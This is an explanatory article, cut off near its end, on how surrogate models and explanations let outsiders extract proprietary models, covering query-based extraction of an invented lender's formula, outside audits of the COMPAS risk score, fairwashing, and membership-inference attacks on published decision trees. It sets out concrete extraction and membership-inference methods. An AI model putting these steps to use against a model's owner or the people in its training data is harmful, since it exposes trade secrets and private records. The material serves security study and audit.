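# How explanations and surrogate models can expose a proprietary model

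## Surrogate models, explanations and what a model's owner wants to keep secret

A surrogate model is trained to reproduce the outputs of another model, called the target model. Surrogates were first used to help people understand the target. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025) traces explainable AI back to the early 1990s, when researchers started to extract readable rules from models whose workings nobody could follow. Surrogates are still used in much the same way. For example, if a hospital's neural network is too large to read, an analyst may fit a small decision tree to its predictions for doctors to study.

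This procedure does not require the consent of the target model's owner. Many companies keep their models proprietary, which means that the parameters (the numbers inside the model that determine its behaviour) stay secret, but they sell or announce the models' decisions every day. An outsider who gathers enough of those decisions can train a surrogate too, which security researchers call model extraction. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) defines it as replicating a proprietary model through a limited number of queries.

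Explanations can make it easier for an outsider to reconstruct a model, but owners often cannot stop giving them. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) describes this problem for lenders. The law in the United States and the European Union requires reasons for high-stakes decisions, and applicants need reasons to dispute mistakes, but no lender would use a model that rivals could reconstruct from those reasons. Zhong and her co-authors want to give a true explanation for every decision while hiding the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the decision changes.

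### Training a surrogate from queries

Query access means that an outsider can send inputs to the target model and see its outputs but not its parameters, usually through a web service. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) surveyed the commercial services available at the time. Google charged at least $0.50 per 1,000 queries, and Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned a confidence score along with the predicted label.

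To train a surrogate, the copier sends a chosen set of inputs to the target, records the outputs, and fits a new model to the resulting pairs, treating the target's outputs as the true answers. The copier then checks how often the two models agree on inputs not used in the fitting. *An Investigation of Interpretability Techniques for Deep Learning in Predictive Process Analytics* (2020) follows the same procedure but starts with the target's training data. A copier rarely has that data, but similar public records, made-up inputs, or inputs that earlier outputs suggest would be informative may be adequate substitutes.

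Zhong and her co-authors formalise a version in which each new query can depend on all the labels and explanations received so far. The copier trains the surrogate after using up the query budget, which is the number of queries the copier may send. So an explanation can help the copier choose the next query and later serve as training material.

The surrogate does not have to be readable if it is only meant as a free substitute for a paid service, so a neural network will do. Someone who wants to know a lender's policy will fit a decision tree instead, because its rules can be read.

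### Agreement and correctness

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the surrogate and target give the same output. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which a model gives the correct answer. The two are easy to confuse, but their values can differ widely.

Suppose a yes-or-no target model is right on 850 of 1,000 cases, and the surrogate agrees with it on 930. On each of the 70 cases where they differ, exactly one model is right, because there are only two possible answers. If the target was right on all 70, the surrogate is right on 850 − 70 = 780 cases. If the target was wrong on all 70, the surrogate is right on 850 + 70 = 920. A fidelity of 93% is thus compatible with any accuracy from 78% to 92%, and the surrogate may well be more accurate than the target, a possibility that Tramèr and his co-authors mention in a footnote. Accuracy is an even poorer guide to fidelity, since two models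 that are each right on 850 cases can disagree on 300 if they are never wrong on the same case.

Whether accuracy or fidelity matters more depends on the copier's goal. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish theft from reconnaissance. A thief wants a model that works and doesn't need it to reproduce the target's mistakes, but someone who studies a copy in order to attack the original does. An auditor also needs the mistakes, because a surrogate that corrects a lender's discriminatory errors can't be used as evidence of them.

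Fidelity also depends on which inputs are used to measure it. Tramèr and his co-authors measured disagreement both on held-out data that resembled the training set and on inputs drawn uniformly from everything the target would accept. The two results can differ widely. If a lender rejects everyone from a small town that supplies 1% of its applicants, a surrogate that misses this rule can still show 99% fidelity on real applicants. *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI* (2024) proves, for a simple setting, that an owner can hide plainly discriminatory decisions in a target so that a surrogate decision tree does not show them. For competitors and regulators alike, high fidelity on ordinary cases is weak evidence about rare ones.

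### A lender with four secret numbers

An invented lender makes the mechanics concrete. It looks at an applicant's income and debts, both in units of $10,000, and at years in employment, and it approves the loan when

$$2 \times \text{income} - 3 \times \text{debts} + \text{years employed} \geq 4.$$

The secret is four numbers: the weights 2, −3 and 1, and the threshold 4. An applicant with income 4, debts 3 and three years of employment scores 8 − 9 + 3 = 2, which is below the threshold, so the lender rejects the application.

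Now suppose the lender runs an online eligibility checker that returns a raw score, the left-hand side minus 4, so that zero or more means approval. The outsider knows that the rule is a weighted sum but knows none of the numbers. Four made-up applicants are enough:

| Income | Debts | Years employed | Score returned | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 | the threshold is 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 | income has weight 2 |
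| 0 | 1 | 0 | −7 | debts have weight −3 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 | years employed have weight 1 |

The copier has fitted nothing here. There are four unknowns and four equations, and the result matches the target on every possible input.

The equation-solving idea comes from Tramèr and his co-authors. Their basic case was logistic regression, a common model that computes a weighted sum like the lender's and converts it into a probability between 0 and 1. A copier who receives the exact probability can recover the sum by applying the inverse function. A model with *d* features has *d* weights and one constant, so *d* + 1 suitably chosen queries are enough to copy it. The researchers tested this on models they had trained themselves as stand-ins for real victims. The attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, cost less than ten cents at Google's prices, and produced copies that agreed with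 the targets on every input tested. The number of queries does not grow with the amount of training data, so a model trained on expensive data is no more expensive to copy.

More complicated models take more queries to copy. For a small neural network with 2,225 unknown parameters, the same team used 11,125 queries to reach 99.96% agreement on test data. The equations for this network could not be solved directly, so the team had to search for a solution numerically.

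If the lender returns only "approved" or "rejected", the copier can look for the points where the answer flips. With no debts and no employment history, approval starts at income 2. With no income and no debts, it starts at four years of employment. With income 5 and no employment history, it ends once debts exceed 2. If the search for each flip starts from a range of ten units, halving the interval ten times locates the flip to about a hundredth of a unit, so roughly thirty queries yield a good approximation of the whole rule. No set of yes-or-no answers can distinguish this rule from one with weights 4, −6 and 2 and threshold 8, because the two make identical decisions, but the copier can predict every decision either way.

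So withholding scores slows copying but doesn't stop it. Tramèr and his co-authors found the same on real model types, where copies made from labels alone matched the target on more than 99% of the input space but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

### The kinds of explanation

An explanation is information the owner releases in addition to the label or score. Most explanations are local, meaning they concern the target's output for one input. Many local explanations are feature attributions, which give each feature a number for its influence on that output.

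A gradient explanation gives, for each feature, the rate at which the target's score changes when that feature changes slightly. For every applicant, the gradient of the lender's model is 2, −3 and 1, which are its weights.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. LIME makes many random variations of one input, collects the target's output for each, and fits a simple model to the results, giving most weight to the variations closest to the original. The simple model's coefficients are the explanation, and they describe the target only near that input.

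*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduces SHAP, which takes the difference between the target model's output for a given input and its average output, and divides it among the features. Each feature's share is the change in expected output when its value becomes known, averaged over all possible orders of revealing the features.

A counterfactual explanation is a nearby input that would have received a different decision. For the rejected applicant above, one counterfactual is the same person with income 5 instead of 4, who exactly meets the decision threshold of 4.

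A global surrogate is a readable model, such as a decision tree, that imitates the target model over all inputs. It can be good enough to replace the target. For example, *When stakes are high* (2020) describes a method for building readable substitutes for black-box models and applies it to insurance pricing.

Lundberg and Lee note that for a weighted sum with independent features, each SHAP value is the feature's weight times its difference from the average. Suppose the lender's average applicant has income 4, debts 1 and five years of employment, for an average raw score of 6. The rejected applicant (income 4, debts 3, three years) has a raw score of −2. The SHAP values are 0 for income, −6 for debts and −2 for employment, which together account for the drop of 8. Income gets a zero because this applicant's income is average, but a reader might think the lender ignores income. A copier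 who knows the averages can divide the −6 for debts by 2, the applicant's difference from the average, to get the weight −3.

Zhong and her co-authors think that true explanations from a rule-based model help a copier much more than attributions do. They point out that LIME and SHAP name variables that mattered without showing how the target combines them, and can be wrong. A true explanation reveals the decision for every case it covers. If the reason for a rejection is "income below $5,000", the copier knows that everyone with an income below $5,000 is rejected. Zhong's team proposes releasing a narrower reason that is still true, such as "income below $5,000 and age 20 or under", which reveals the decision for fewer cases. Their ranking of the two risks seems right for complicated targets, but it fails for a target as simple as the invented lender, where the attributions contain the entire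 rule.

### What the owner can lose

The most direct loss is the model's confidential logic: which features count, how much, and where the thresholds lie. This loss need not involve any individual's data, though people often treat it as a privacy problem. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a survey of attacks that exploit explanations by Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), states that extraction strictly targets model confidentiality, not personal privacy. The survey covers extraction anyway because the research literature treats the two together and because a copied model can help with later attacks on personal data. The distinction matters when choosing a remedy, because techniques that hide whether a person's record was in the training data do not stop a rival from copying the decision rule.

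Commercial value can go with the logic. A customer who has copied a pay-per-query model stops paying for queries, and a provider that trains models cheaply in the hope of earning the money back on predictions never earns it back. The law protects some of this value as a trade secret. Under Article 2 of the European Union's Trade Secrets Directive, in the chapter *Subject matter and scope*, information qualifies if it meets three conditions:

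1. It is secret, in the sense that people who normally deal with such information do not generally know it and cannot readily get at it.
2. It has commercial value because it is secret.
3. The person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

The federal definition in the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) is similar and adds that reverse engineering is not an improper means of acquiring a secret. A lender whose website reveals its formula in four queries would have some trouble meeting the first and third conditions.

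Users may also learn the rule and act on it without copying the model. A loan applicant who knows that debts count three times as heavily as years of employment can pay off a debt, which makes them a better risk, or move it into a relative's name for a month, which does not. Spam and fraud filters lose nearly all their value when users learn the rule, because they work only while senders cannot predict them. For a lender, the effects are mixed, because the same knowledge also lets applicants notice that the lender recorded the wrong debts and contest the decision. Any explanation that helps them do this will also be of some use for gaming the rule.

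The remaining loss falls mainly on the people whose records the owner used for training. Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in the training data. If a model was trained on patients with some disease, membership alone can reveal a diagnosis. Some explanations show training records directly, so no inference is needed. Allana and colleagues give the example of influence functions, which explain a prediction by identifying the training examples that affected it most.

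A copied model can be a step towards this kind of harm. Tramèr and his co-authors worked with a face-recognition model trained on photographs of 40 people. Reconstructing recognisable images of all 40 through the query interface would have taken about 800,000 queries. Instead, they extracted a copy with 41,216 queries and attacked the copy, and the resulting images looked the same as those from the original model.

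### How much the explanation itself adds

A successful copy made with the help of explanations does not prove that the explanations were to blame. The invented lender's checker gave everything away through scores alone. The right comparison, as Oksuz and colleagues set it out, is between a copier who has the explanation and the same copier without it. They write the difference, the marginal leakage, as

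$$\Delta_{XAI} = M(A \mid o, e, K, Q) - M(A \mid o, K, Q).$$

Here *A* is the attack and *M* measures its success, for instance by the fidelity of the copy. In both terms, the attacker has the target's ordinary outputs *o*, background knowledge *K* and a query budget *Q*, but only one term includes the explanation *e*. If *M* measures error instead, the sign of the difference flips.

Suppose the lender also returns a gradient with each raw score. With a budget of four queries, the gradient's marginal leakage is zero, because the scores already give a perfect copy. With a budget of one query, the marginal leakage is large, because a score alone leaves one equation with four unknowns, while the gradient supplies the three weights and the score then fixes the threshold, which gives a perfect copy. The same explanation from the same model can be harmless or very damaging depending on the query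 budget and what else the service returns, so a leakage figure means little without those details.

Published experiments often fall short of this standard. Oksuz and colleagues reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations and found that in many of them the attack method or the query strategy changed along with the explanation, so there is no way to tell which change caused the difference in results. The word "query" is also ambiguous. In a timing example from Ribeiro and colleagues, one LIME explanation used 5,000 variations of the input. The copier sends one request if the lender computes that explanation, but 5,000 if the copier has to run LIME from outside.

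This is also why calling a system "black-box" does not describe a risk. The term means only that the parameters are hidden, and the lender's parameters were hidden throughout. Yet the copier needed about thirty queries when the service returned bare decisions, four when it returned scores and one when it added gradients. Oksuz and colleagues therefore separate what an attacker knows about the model from what the service discloses, and they ask in addition how the attacker came by the explanation. They find five routes, here with the lender as illustration:

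1. **Target-released.** The lender explains its decision to whoever sent the query, and the sender is the copier.
2. **Attacker-derived.** The lender explains nothing, and the copier works out an explanation from the lender's answers, or from a surrogate trained on them.
3. **Secondary disclosure.** The lender explains a rejection to a genuine applicant, whose letter the copier later buys, steals or finds online.
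4. **Privileged access.** The copier gets at material that normally stays with the people who build, debug or inspect the model.
5. **Released global artifact.** The lender publishes a global surrogate, and anyone can download it.

Switching off the explanation page closes only the first route. Limiting queries slows the first two but has no effect on a leaked letter or a published tree, neither of which can be recalled. A leaked letter also puts the applicant at risk, as well as the lender, because a stranger may be able to use it to reconstruct the applicant's private details even if the applicant's record was never in the training data. Oksuz and colleagues therefore want any account of a risk to name who sent the query, whose record the explanation concerns and who the attacker is.

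## Approximating the COMPAS risk score with a readable model

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a proprietary tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its owner, Northpointe (now trading as equivant), sells it to US courts, jails and corrections departments. Staff complete a questionnaire from the defendant's criminal file and an interview, and the software returns scores from 1 to 10, including one for any new offence and one for a violent offence. Northpointe publishes which questions feed into which part of the score, but treats the weights and calculation method as a trade secret.

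Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, challenged this secrecy. Prosecutors believed he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. COMPAS rated him high risk on every scale, and the judge cited the rating as one reason for refusing probation. Loomis argued that using the score at sentencing denied him due process, because he could not check its accuracy without knowing how the software calculated it.

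The Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The COMPAS report listed 21 questions with Loomis's answers, among them 12 earlier arrests, so he could check the inputs. The sentencing judge had seen the same report as Loomis and had said the sentence would have been the same without it. But the court barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision. It also required every report that contains a score to warn that the tool's owner has withheld how the score weighs the factors. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017 (SCOTUSblog, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*).

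A defendant who can correct the inputs still cannot tell whether the formula uses those inputs sensibly. In Loomis's case, the two sides disagreed about how it used gender. Loomis believed it counted gender as a risk factor, while the state believed it only compared each offender with others of the same sex. The court approved the use of gender without finding out which was true.

### Two models trained on published scores

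The COMPAS formula was secret, but ProPublica, a news organisation, had obtained thousands of the scores through a public records request to Broward County, Florida. It published them with each person's age, race, sex and criminal record, and whether they later reoffended. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) used this data, which covered fewer than 7,000 people, to audit COMPAS.

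They had no query service, but they did not need one because the county had already released the scores. Northpointe therefore could not have stopped them by limiting queries or charging for them. However, someone who copies a model this way cannot choose the inputs. The made-up applicants sent to the invented lender were informative because each isolated the effect of one number. Among real defendants, age, record and job history vary together, so their effects are harder to separate.

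The researchers trained two models. The first, the mimic, is a surrogate in the usual sense and predicts the COMPAS score. The second, the outcome model, has the same form and the same inputs but predicts whether the person reoffended. Both are additive, which means that the prediction is a sum of separate contributions:

$$\text{prediction} = h_0 + h_1(\text{age}) + h_2(\text{prior offences}) + h_3(\text{race}) + h_4(\text{gender}) + \dots$$

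Each *h* is a curve that a reader can plot, and unlike the fixed weights in the lender's formula, it can bend. The model class, iGAM, also allows terms for pairs of features. In the outcome model, a logistic function turns the sum into a probability. Because each model sums its features' contributions, a reader can subtract one model's curve from the other's. If the mimic's curve is higher than the outcome model's at some age, COMPAS appears to rate people of that age as riskier than they turned out to be.

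Before relying on the method, Tan and colleagues tried it on scores they already knew something about. One was a published formula for the chance that a person stopped by New York police has a weapon. It gives 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. Trained on 126,457 scored stops, the mimic model recovered these weights and gave every other feature zero. Another was the Chicago police's score for involvement in shootings. The police had said which eight of the 16 features in a public file went into the score, and the mimic model gave no importance to the other eight, which included race and sex.

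The mimic of the COMPAS score and the outcome model largely agree about prior offences, and about age between 20 and 70. But the mimic assigns low risk to people aged 18 and 19, who seem to be the riskiest group in the outcome model. It also overstates the risk of Black defendants and women, and understates the risk of white defendants and men, compared with the recorded outcomes. Some of these findings are uncertain because only 3% of the people in the data were between 18 and 20, only 19% were women, and the recorded outcomes may themselves reflect discrimination.

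A bigger problem is that the mimic was not very accurate. For a numerical score, fidelity means closeness rather than exact agreement, and the researchers measured it by root mean square error, a typical size of miss that gives large misses extra weight. The mimic's error was 2.0 points on the ten-point scale. If scores ran evenly from 1 to 10, guessing 5.5 for everybody would give an error of about 2.9. A linear model had an error of 2.1, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees and is much harder to read, had an error of 2.0, so readability was not what limited the mimic's accuracy.

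Tan and colleagues suspected that the data lacked something COMPAS uses, so they devised a test. Suppose COMPAS counts drug use, drug users reoffend more often, and the data doesn't record drug use. The mimic will underestimate drug users' scores and the outcome model will underestimate their reoffending, so both models will make errors on the same people. If nothing important is missing, the two models' errors should be unrelated. The correlation between them was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and about zero for the three other scores the team audited.

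A correlation of 0.1 is weak evidence by itself, but a second check supports the same conclusion. Adding 3,000 more people to the mimic's training data reduced its error only from 2.0 to 1.98, and cutting the data to 1,000 people raised it only to 2.1. Data on more people would therefore not have helped much, though more information about each person might have.

### Reconstructing the effect of age

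According to Northpointe's documentation, the raw COMPAS score (the number behind the 1-to-10 scale) is a weighted sum of two age variables and several subscales, each computed from a group of questions. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) points out that the Broward data has no answers to the 12 questions on work and education or the 10 on substance abuse. Rudin and her co-authors therefore think the mimic is not valid evidence of how COMPAS uses any feature, even those in the data. If age is correlated with the missing answers, the mimic will use age to make up for them, and its age curve will be wrong.

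The researchers looked for a part of the formula that they could recover despite missing answers. According to the documentation, current age and age at first arrest are the only inputs that can lower a score; all others can only raise it. The lowest raw score at each age should therefore belong to someone first arrested at that age who has no other factors that raise the score. In a plot of everyone's raw score against age, the bottom edge shows what age contributes. Missing answers can only move people above that edge.

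If the documented formula were right, the edge would be a straight line. It was a curve. For the violence score, the team estimated these slopes:

| Age | Change in raw violence score per year of age |
|---|---|
| Up to 21.8 | −0.205 |
| 21.8 to 34.5 | −0.070 |
| 34.5 to 47.9 | −0.040 |
| Over 47.9 | −0.026 |

An extra year of age lowers the score about eight times as much at 20 as at 60. The estimate uses only 92 people and assumes that, for most ages, the data includes someone with the lowest possible value on every subscale. The team could check this assumption only for the subscales it had.

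The reconstruction and the mimic, two surrogates for the same secret score from the same county, contradict each other about the youngest defendants. In the mimic, being 18 or 19 goes with a low score, while in the reconstruction age adds the most to the scores of the youngest people. The reconstruction looks more trustworthy on this point, because the mimic may be using age as a substitute for things that an 18-year-old has had little time to accumulate.

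The team then subtracted the age contribution and tried to predict the rest of the score. Criminal history explained surprisingly little of it. Adding race reduced the error for the general score only slightly, from 0.521 to 0.506 in the best model. ProPublica had reported that Black defendants got higher scores even after allowing for age and criminal record, but it had sorted people into three broad age bands. The median age in the data was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants, so Black defendants may well have been younger within each band too. Some of the effect of age could then show up as an effect of race.

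Rudin and colleagues conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history. That conclusion may be a little strong, because much of the score remains unexplained and may come from the missing questions on work and drugs, which the team expects to be correlated with race.

### The owner's reply

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, replying for the company, objected that the documented formula was an informal description for practitioners and that the guide was not meant to cover how the software transforms its variables. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) quote this reply in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* and point out that the guide contains an equation. They also take the reply as a sign that COMPAS transforms age, as they had inferred. That seems a fair reading, though the reply is not an outright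 admission.

Other objections were more serious. COMPAS counts arrests, but the team had counted charges, and one arrest can produce several charges. When they redid the analysis with arrests, a clearer relationship between the score and criminal history began to appear, which weakens their earlier claim that criminal history hardly matters. The company, equivant, also objected to the statement that COMPAS uses 137 variables. It had made the same complaint about other researchers in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, where it explained that most of the 137 items assess a person's needs and are not used in the risk score. The violence score uses at most 26.

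Jackson and Mendoza added that every agency using COMPAS already has full access to its variables, logic and scoring. Rudin and colleagues reply that the defendant does not. But they also report that the company described the score as logistic regression on a small set of transformed inputs, and that it was trying to make the model public under a patent. An imperfect copy led the company to disclose more about the formula than Loomis's lawsuit did.

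### Why two different rules can agree

Neither team produced a faithful copy of COMPAS. Even a copy that matched nearly every score might use a different rule.

A readable model that approximates the COMPAS score does not necessarily use the same inputs as COMPAS. In an invented example with 1,000 defendants, a secret model labels everyone without a job as high risk. An outsider who has no employment data fits a surrogate that labels everyone with two or more prior arrests as high risk.

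| | No job (target: high risk) | Job (target: low risk) |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more arrests (surrogate: high risk) | 380 | 30 |
| Fewer than two arrests (surrogate: low risk) | 20 | 570 |

The two rules share no inputs, but they agree on 380 + 570 = 950 people, so the fidelity is 95%. They agree because people with arrests in this population also tend to be out of work. Now suppose the 400 people without a job all find one. The target labels all of them low risk, but the surrogate still labels 380 of them high risk, so fidelity for this group drops from 95% to 5%. Anyone who used the surrogate to advise them would have wrongly said that finding a job would not change their risk label.

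An outsider who could query the model and thought to test employment could expose the difference by submitting the same person twice, once with a job and once without. Published scores rarely contain such pairs. Still, a mimic that agrees with a model sometimes does reveal its logic. The mimic of the New York formula matched its output almost perfectly and also recovered its weights, because the data contained every input, the mimic could represent the formula, and there were enough stops to separate the effects of the features.

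The same difficulty affects the findings about race. If a mimic can predict the scores accurately only by using race, scores differ by race among people who otherwise look alike in the data. That may be reason enough to investigate, but it does not show whether the formula contains race, a substitute for race, or some unrecorded factor that happens to be correlated with it. Rudin and colleagues found that for each of their models that used race, another model without it was almost as accurate.

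### Choosing a flattering surrogate

When many surrogates fit about equally well, the owner can pick the one that looks best. *Fairwashing* (2019) names this practice and presents LaundryML, an algorithm that searches for rule lists (chains of if-then rules) that imitate the target and appear fair. In the example above, an owner who wanted to hide that the model penalises unemployment could publish the arrests rule and truthfully claim 95% fidelity. This differs from altering the target so that a surrogate tree misses its discriminatory decisions, because the target stays unchanged.

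The same trick works with explanations of single decisions. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a hypothetical bank that favours one demographic group. The bank could tell a rejected applicant that they would have got the loan with twice the income, without mentioning that they would also have got it if they belonged to the favoured group.

Testing a surrogate on new cases may not reveal that it makes the target look fairer than it is. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that such a surrogate, built around one set of people, can also fit the target's decisions about others, and can even be used to justify other black-box models. They propose measuring how much unfairness varies across all high-fidelity surrogates. If the range is wide, a single surrogate is poor evidence of whether the target is fair. Critics should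 have to report the range too, since they could just as easily pick the surrogate that makes the target look worst.

### Copying as audit, and readable models from the start

Despite these limits, copying COMPAS served the public. Outsiders found that the owner's published formula did not match the actual scores, which no defendant could have discovered from a single report. They also found scores that looked like mistakes. One person with 22 arrests and 40 charges had the lowest possible violence score, although no factor in the documentation could offset such a record. Rudin and colleagues suspect that inputs were wrong or missing.

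They are too pessimistic in warning that even a 1% error rate in data entry could put several mistakes on almost every questionnaire. With 137 independent answers, about 75% of questionnaires would contain at least one error, and about 23% would contain one among the 26 answers that can affect the violence score. But 23% is still a lot when the result may influence whether someone goes free. Glenn Rodríguez was denied parole after an error on his COMPAS form, and when he found the error he could not show that it had changed his score. He had no right comparable to the right to an explanation under European law.

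These copies probably did the owner little harm, because nobody could sell a substitute that is typically off by two points out of ten. Defendants also have limited ability to game the score, since they cannot change their age or erase old arrests, although they could slant their answers to interview questions.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explaining black boxes after the fact tends to perpetuate bad practice, and that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read from the start. With such a model, fidelity is not a concern because the published rule produces the decisions.

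A rule for predicting recidivism can be very short. Rudin and colleagues give an example that predicts a new arrest for men aged 19 or 20, for anyone aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. They don't recommend this rule, but they cite several studies in which readable models predicted reoffending as well as black boxes. Tan and colleagues found similar results. Given a random reoffender and a random non-reoffender, their readable outcome model ranked the reoffender as riskier 74% of the time, compared with 73% for the random forest.

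Readable models can still be unfair. A rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under wrongly flags Black defendants in Broward County more often than white ones, because the Black defendants are younger on average. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova objected that bias from unrepresentative data may be no easier to detect in a simple model than in a black box. Rudin and colleagues answer that in many real cases it would be much easier. More convincingly, they add that when people know a model uses age, they can at least argue about whether that is fair.

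The remaining argument for secrecy is that companies won't invest in models they cannot protect. Rudin and colleagues accept that Northpointe's years of research seem to deserve some protection, but they say academics will build equally good models at no cost to the courts. Law professor Brandon Garrett notes in *Justice in Forensic Algorithms* that many common risk instruments are already neither secret nor particularly complex. This answer is weaker for a lender, which has competitors and pays for its own models. Rudin's later work with Zhong and Chen addresses that case.

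## Publishing a decision tree that imitates the model

The outsiders who copied COMPAS had to infer its logic from scores that a county had released, but a model's owner can also publish a readable imitation itself. A company that owes people an explanation but wants to keep its neural network secret may choose this as a compromise. The imitation is usually a decision tree, a series of questions about a record (such as "Is income above $40,000?") in which every path ends at a leaf with a decision. Anyone who reads the tree learns roughly how the network decides, but the tree can also reveal who was in the training data, which the owner may not expect.

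### How TREPAN builds a tree

In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that builds a decision tree imitating a target model. It does this by querying the model and using the data on which the owner trained it.

1. TREPAN sends every training record to the target and uses the target's output as the record's label, in place of the true answer.
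2. It starts with a single leaf that holds all the records, then repeatedly splits the leaf where a split could add the most fidelity. A leaf's priority is the share of records that reach it times the share of those on which tree and target disagree. A leaf that 10% of records reach, with 50% disagreement, scores 0.05 and goes ahead of one that 40% reach with 10% disagreement, which scores 0.04.
3. To choose the question for that leaf, it considers a minimum number of records (1,000 in the original experiments). If too few training records reach the leaf, TREPAN makes up more that fit the path so far and asks the target to label them. It draws each made-up value from that feature's distribution in the training data. A question can combine conditions, such as "at least two of these three".
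4. It stops splitting a leaf once it is confident that nearly all records there get the same output from the target. The tree also has a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 questions.

The made-up records in step 3 are the main advantage over ordinary tree-building, which runs short of data towards the bottom of the tree.

Craven and Shavlik tested the method on four tasks. On heart disease, with data on only 303 patients, the neural network was right on 84.5% of test cases. The TREPAN tree agreed with the network on 94.1% of them and was right on 81.8%. C4.5, a standard algorithm that learned a tree from the true diagnoses, was right on 71.0%. On the other three tasks, the TREPAN tree beat the C4.5 tree by only one to three percentage points. A rival who downloads a published tree may therefore get a better tree than they could have trained on the owner's own data.

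Query limits can't protect a published tree, because anyone with the file can run it on their own computer as often as they like without the owner knowing. Oksuz and colleagues therefore want owners to test for privacy leaks before publication.

### How a membership attack works

A model tends to fit the records it was trained on slightly better than new ones, so its outputs for the two groups may differ. The attacker looks for this difference but does not know in advance what form it takes for a particular target. The usual solution is to train a shadow model, which is the attacker's own imitation of the target. The attacker knows which records the shadow model was trained on, so they can study how its outputs differ between those records and others, then look for the same pattern in the target's outputs.

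Naretto, Monreale and Giannotti (2025), in *Evaluating the Privacy Exposure of Interpretable Global and Local Explainers*, present REVEAL, a framework that runs such an attack on both a target and its surrogate and compares the results. Of the three attacks they used, the original one, which they call MIA, needs the probability that the model gives each class. They trained six shadow models for it, then another model to separate members from non-members by their probabilities.

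LABELONLY needs only the predicted labels. It makes 1,000 slightly altered versions of a record and counts how many keep the same label. If 970 do, the record is probably far from the decision boundary, and the attacker takes this as a sign that it was in the training data. The attacker uses the shadow model to set the cut-off. ALOA works in the same way but needs no statistics about the training data, so the attacker can build the shadow model from random records.

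Training a shadow model takes many labelled records. The researchers set aside 30% of each dataset for building attacks, which is thousands of records even for the smallest dataset. A web service might notice that many queries, but an attacker who downloads the tree can use it to label all the records without querying the service.

### Attacks on the published tree

The researchers used three datasets. Adult has 48,842 records, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Bank has 150,000 customers to classify as good or bad creditors. Synth has 30,000 artificial records in three classes. On each dataset, the researchers trained a random forest and a neural network as targets, then built a TREPAN tree to imitate each target. For comparison, they also trained an ordinary decision tree directly on the data.

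In the experiments, the attacker has one of two levels of knowledge. With "noisy data", the attacker has records from the same source as the training data, with 10% noise added. With "no data", the attacker knows only how many features a record has and generates random records. The main measure is recall, the share of training records that the attack correctly flags as members.

| Target | Attack | Attacker has | Recall against target | Recall against its TREPAN tree | Recall against ordinary tree |
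|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, forest | MIA | no data | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Bank, network | MIA | noisy data | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Synth, network | MIA | no data | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Adult, forest | LABELONLY | noisy data | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Bank, forest | ALOA | no data | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Synth, network | ALOA | noisy data | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

Across all 36 such comparisons, recall was higher against the TREPAN tree than against the target in 31, the same in three and lower in two. But in 14 of the 31, the increase was five percentage points or less.

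The biggest rises come from MIA, mostly because it did so badly against the targets. An attacker with no data who could choose the best attack would gain 4 points of recall from the Adult forest's tree, compared with 41 using MIA. ALOA already had a recall of 0.78 against the forest, and the best attack on the tree reached 0.82. The Adult network is stronger evidence for the researchers' conclusion. With no data, the best recall rose from 0.52 against the network to 0.77 against its tree.

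The ordinary tree leaked about as much as the imitations. Its recall was within ten points of the TREPAN tree's in 27 of the 36 comparisons, and about three points lower on average. So the leak seems to come from fitting a tree to private records, and imitating a secret model adds little. An owner who follows Rudin's advice and uses a readable model from the start would face much the same risk when publishing it.

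### How well guessing would do

Recall can mislead, because an attacker who flags every record as a member has a recall of 1.00. Precision, the share of flagged records that are members, is a useful check. In REVEAL's tests it was mostly between 0.65 and 0.85. Random flagging has a precision equal to the share of members among the tested records, so these figures are evidence of a successful attack only if they exceed that share.

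Naretto and colleagues do not report this share, but their other work suggests a figure. In *Privacy Risk of Global Explainers*, Naretto, Monreale and Giannotti call for testing the attack on the whole training set plus some unseen records. In *Explainable AI methods and their interplay with privacy protection*, Naretto (2023) describes experiments on the same datasets in which a target model was trained on 70% of the records set aside for it and tested on the other 30%. If REVEAL's attacks were tested on those same records, 70% of the records were members, and guessing would have a precision of 0.70.

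On that assumption, the published recall and precision imply the following numbers for every 1,000 records tested with MIA:

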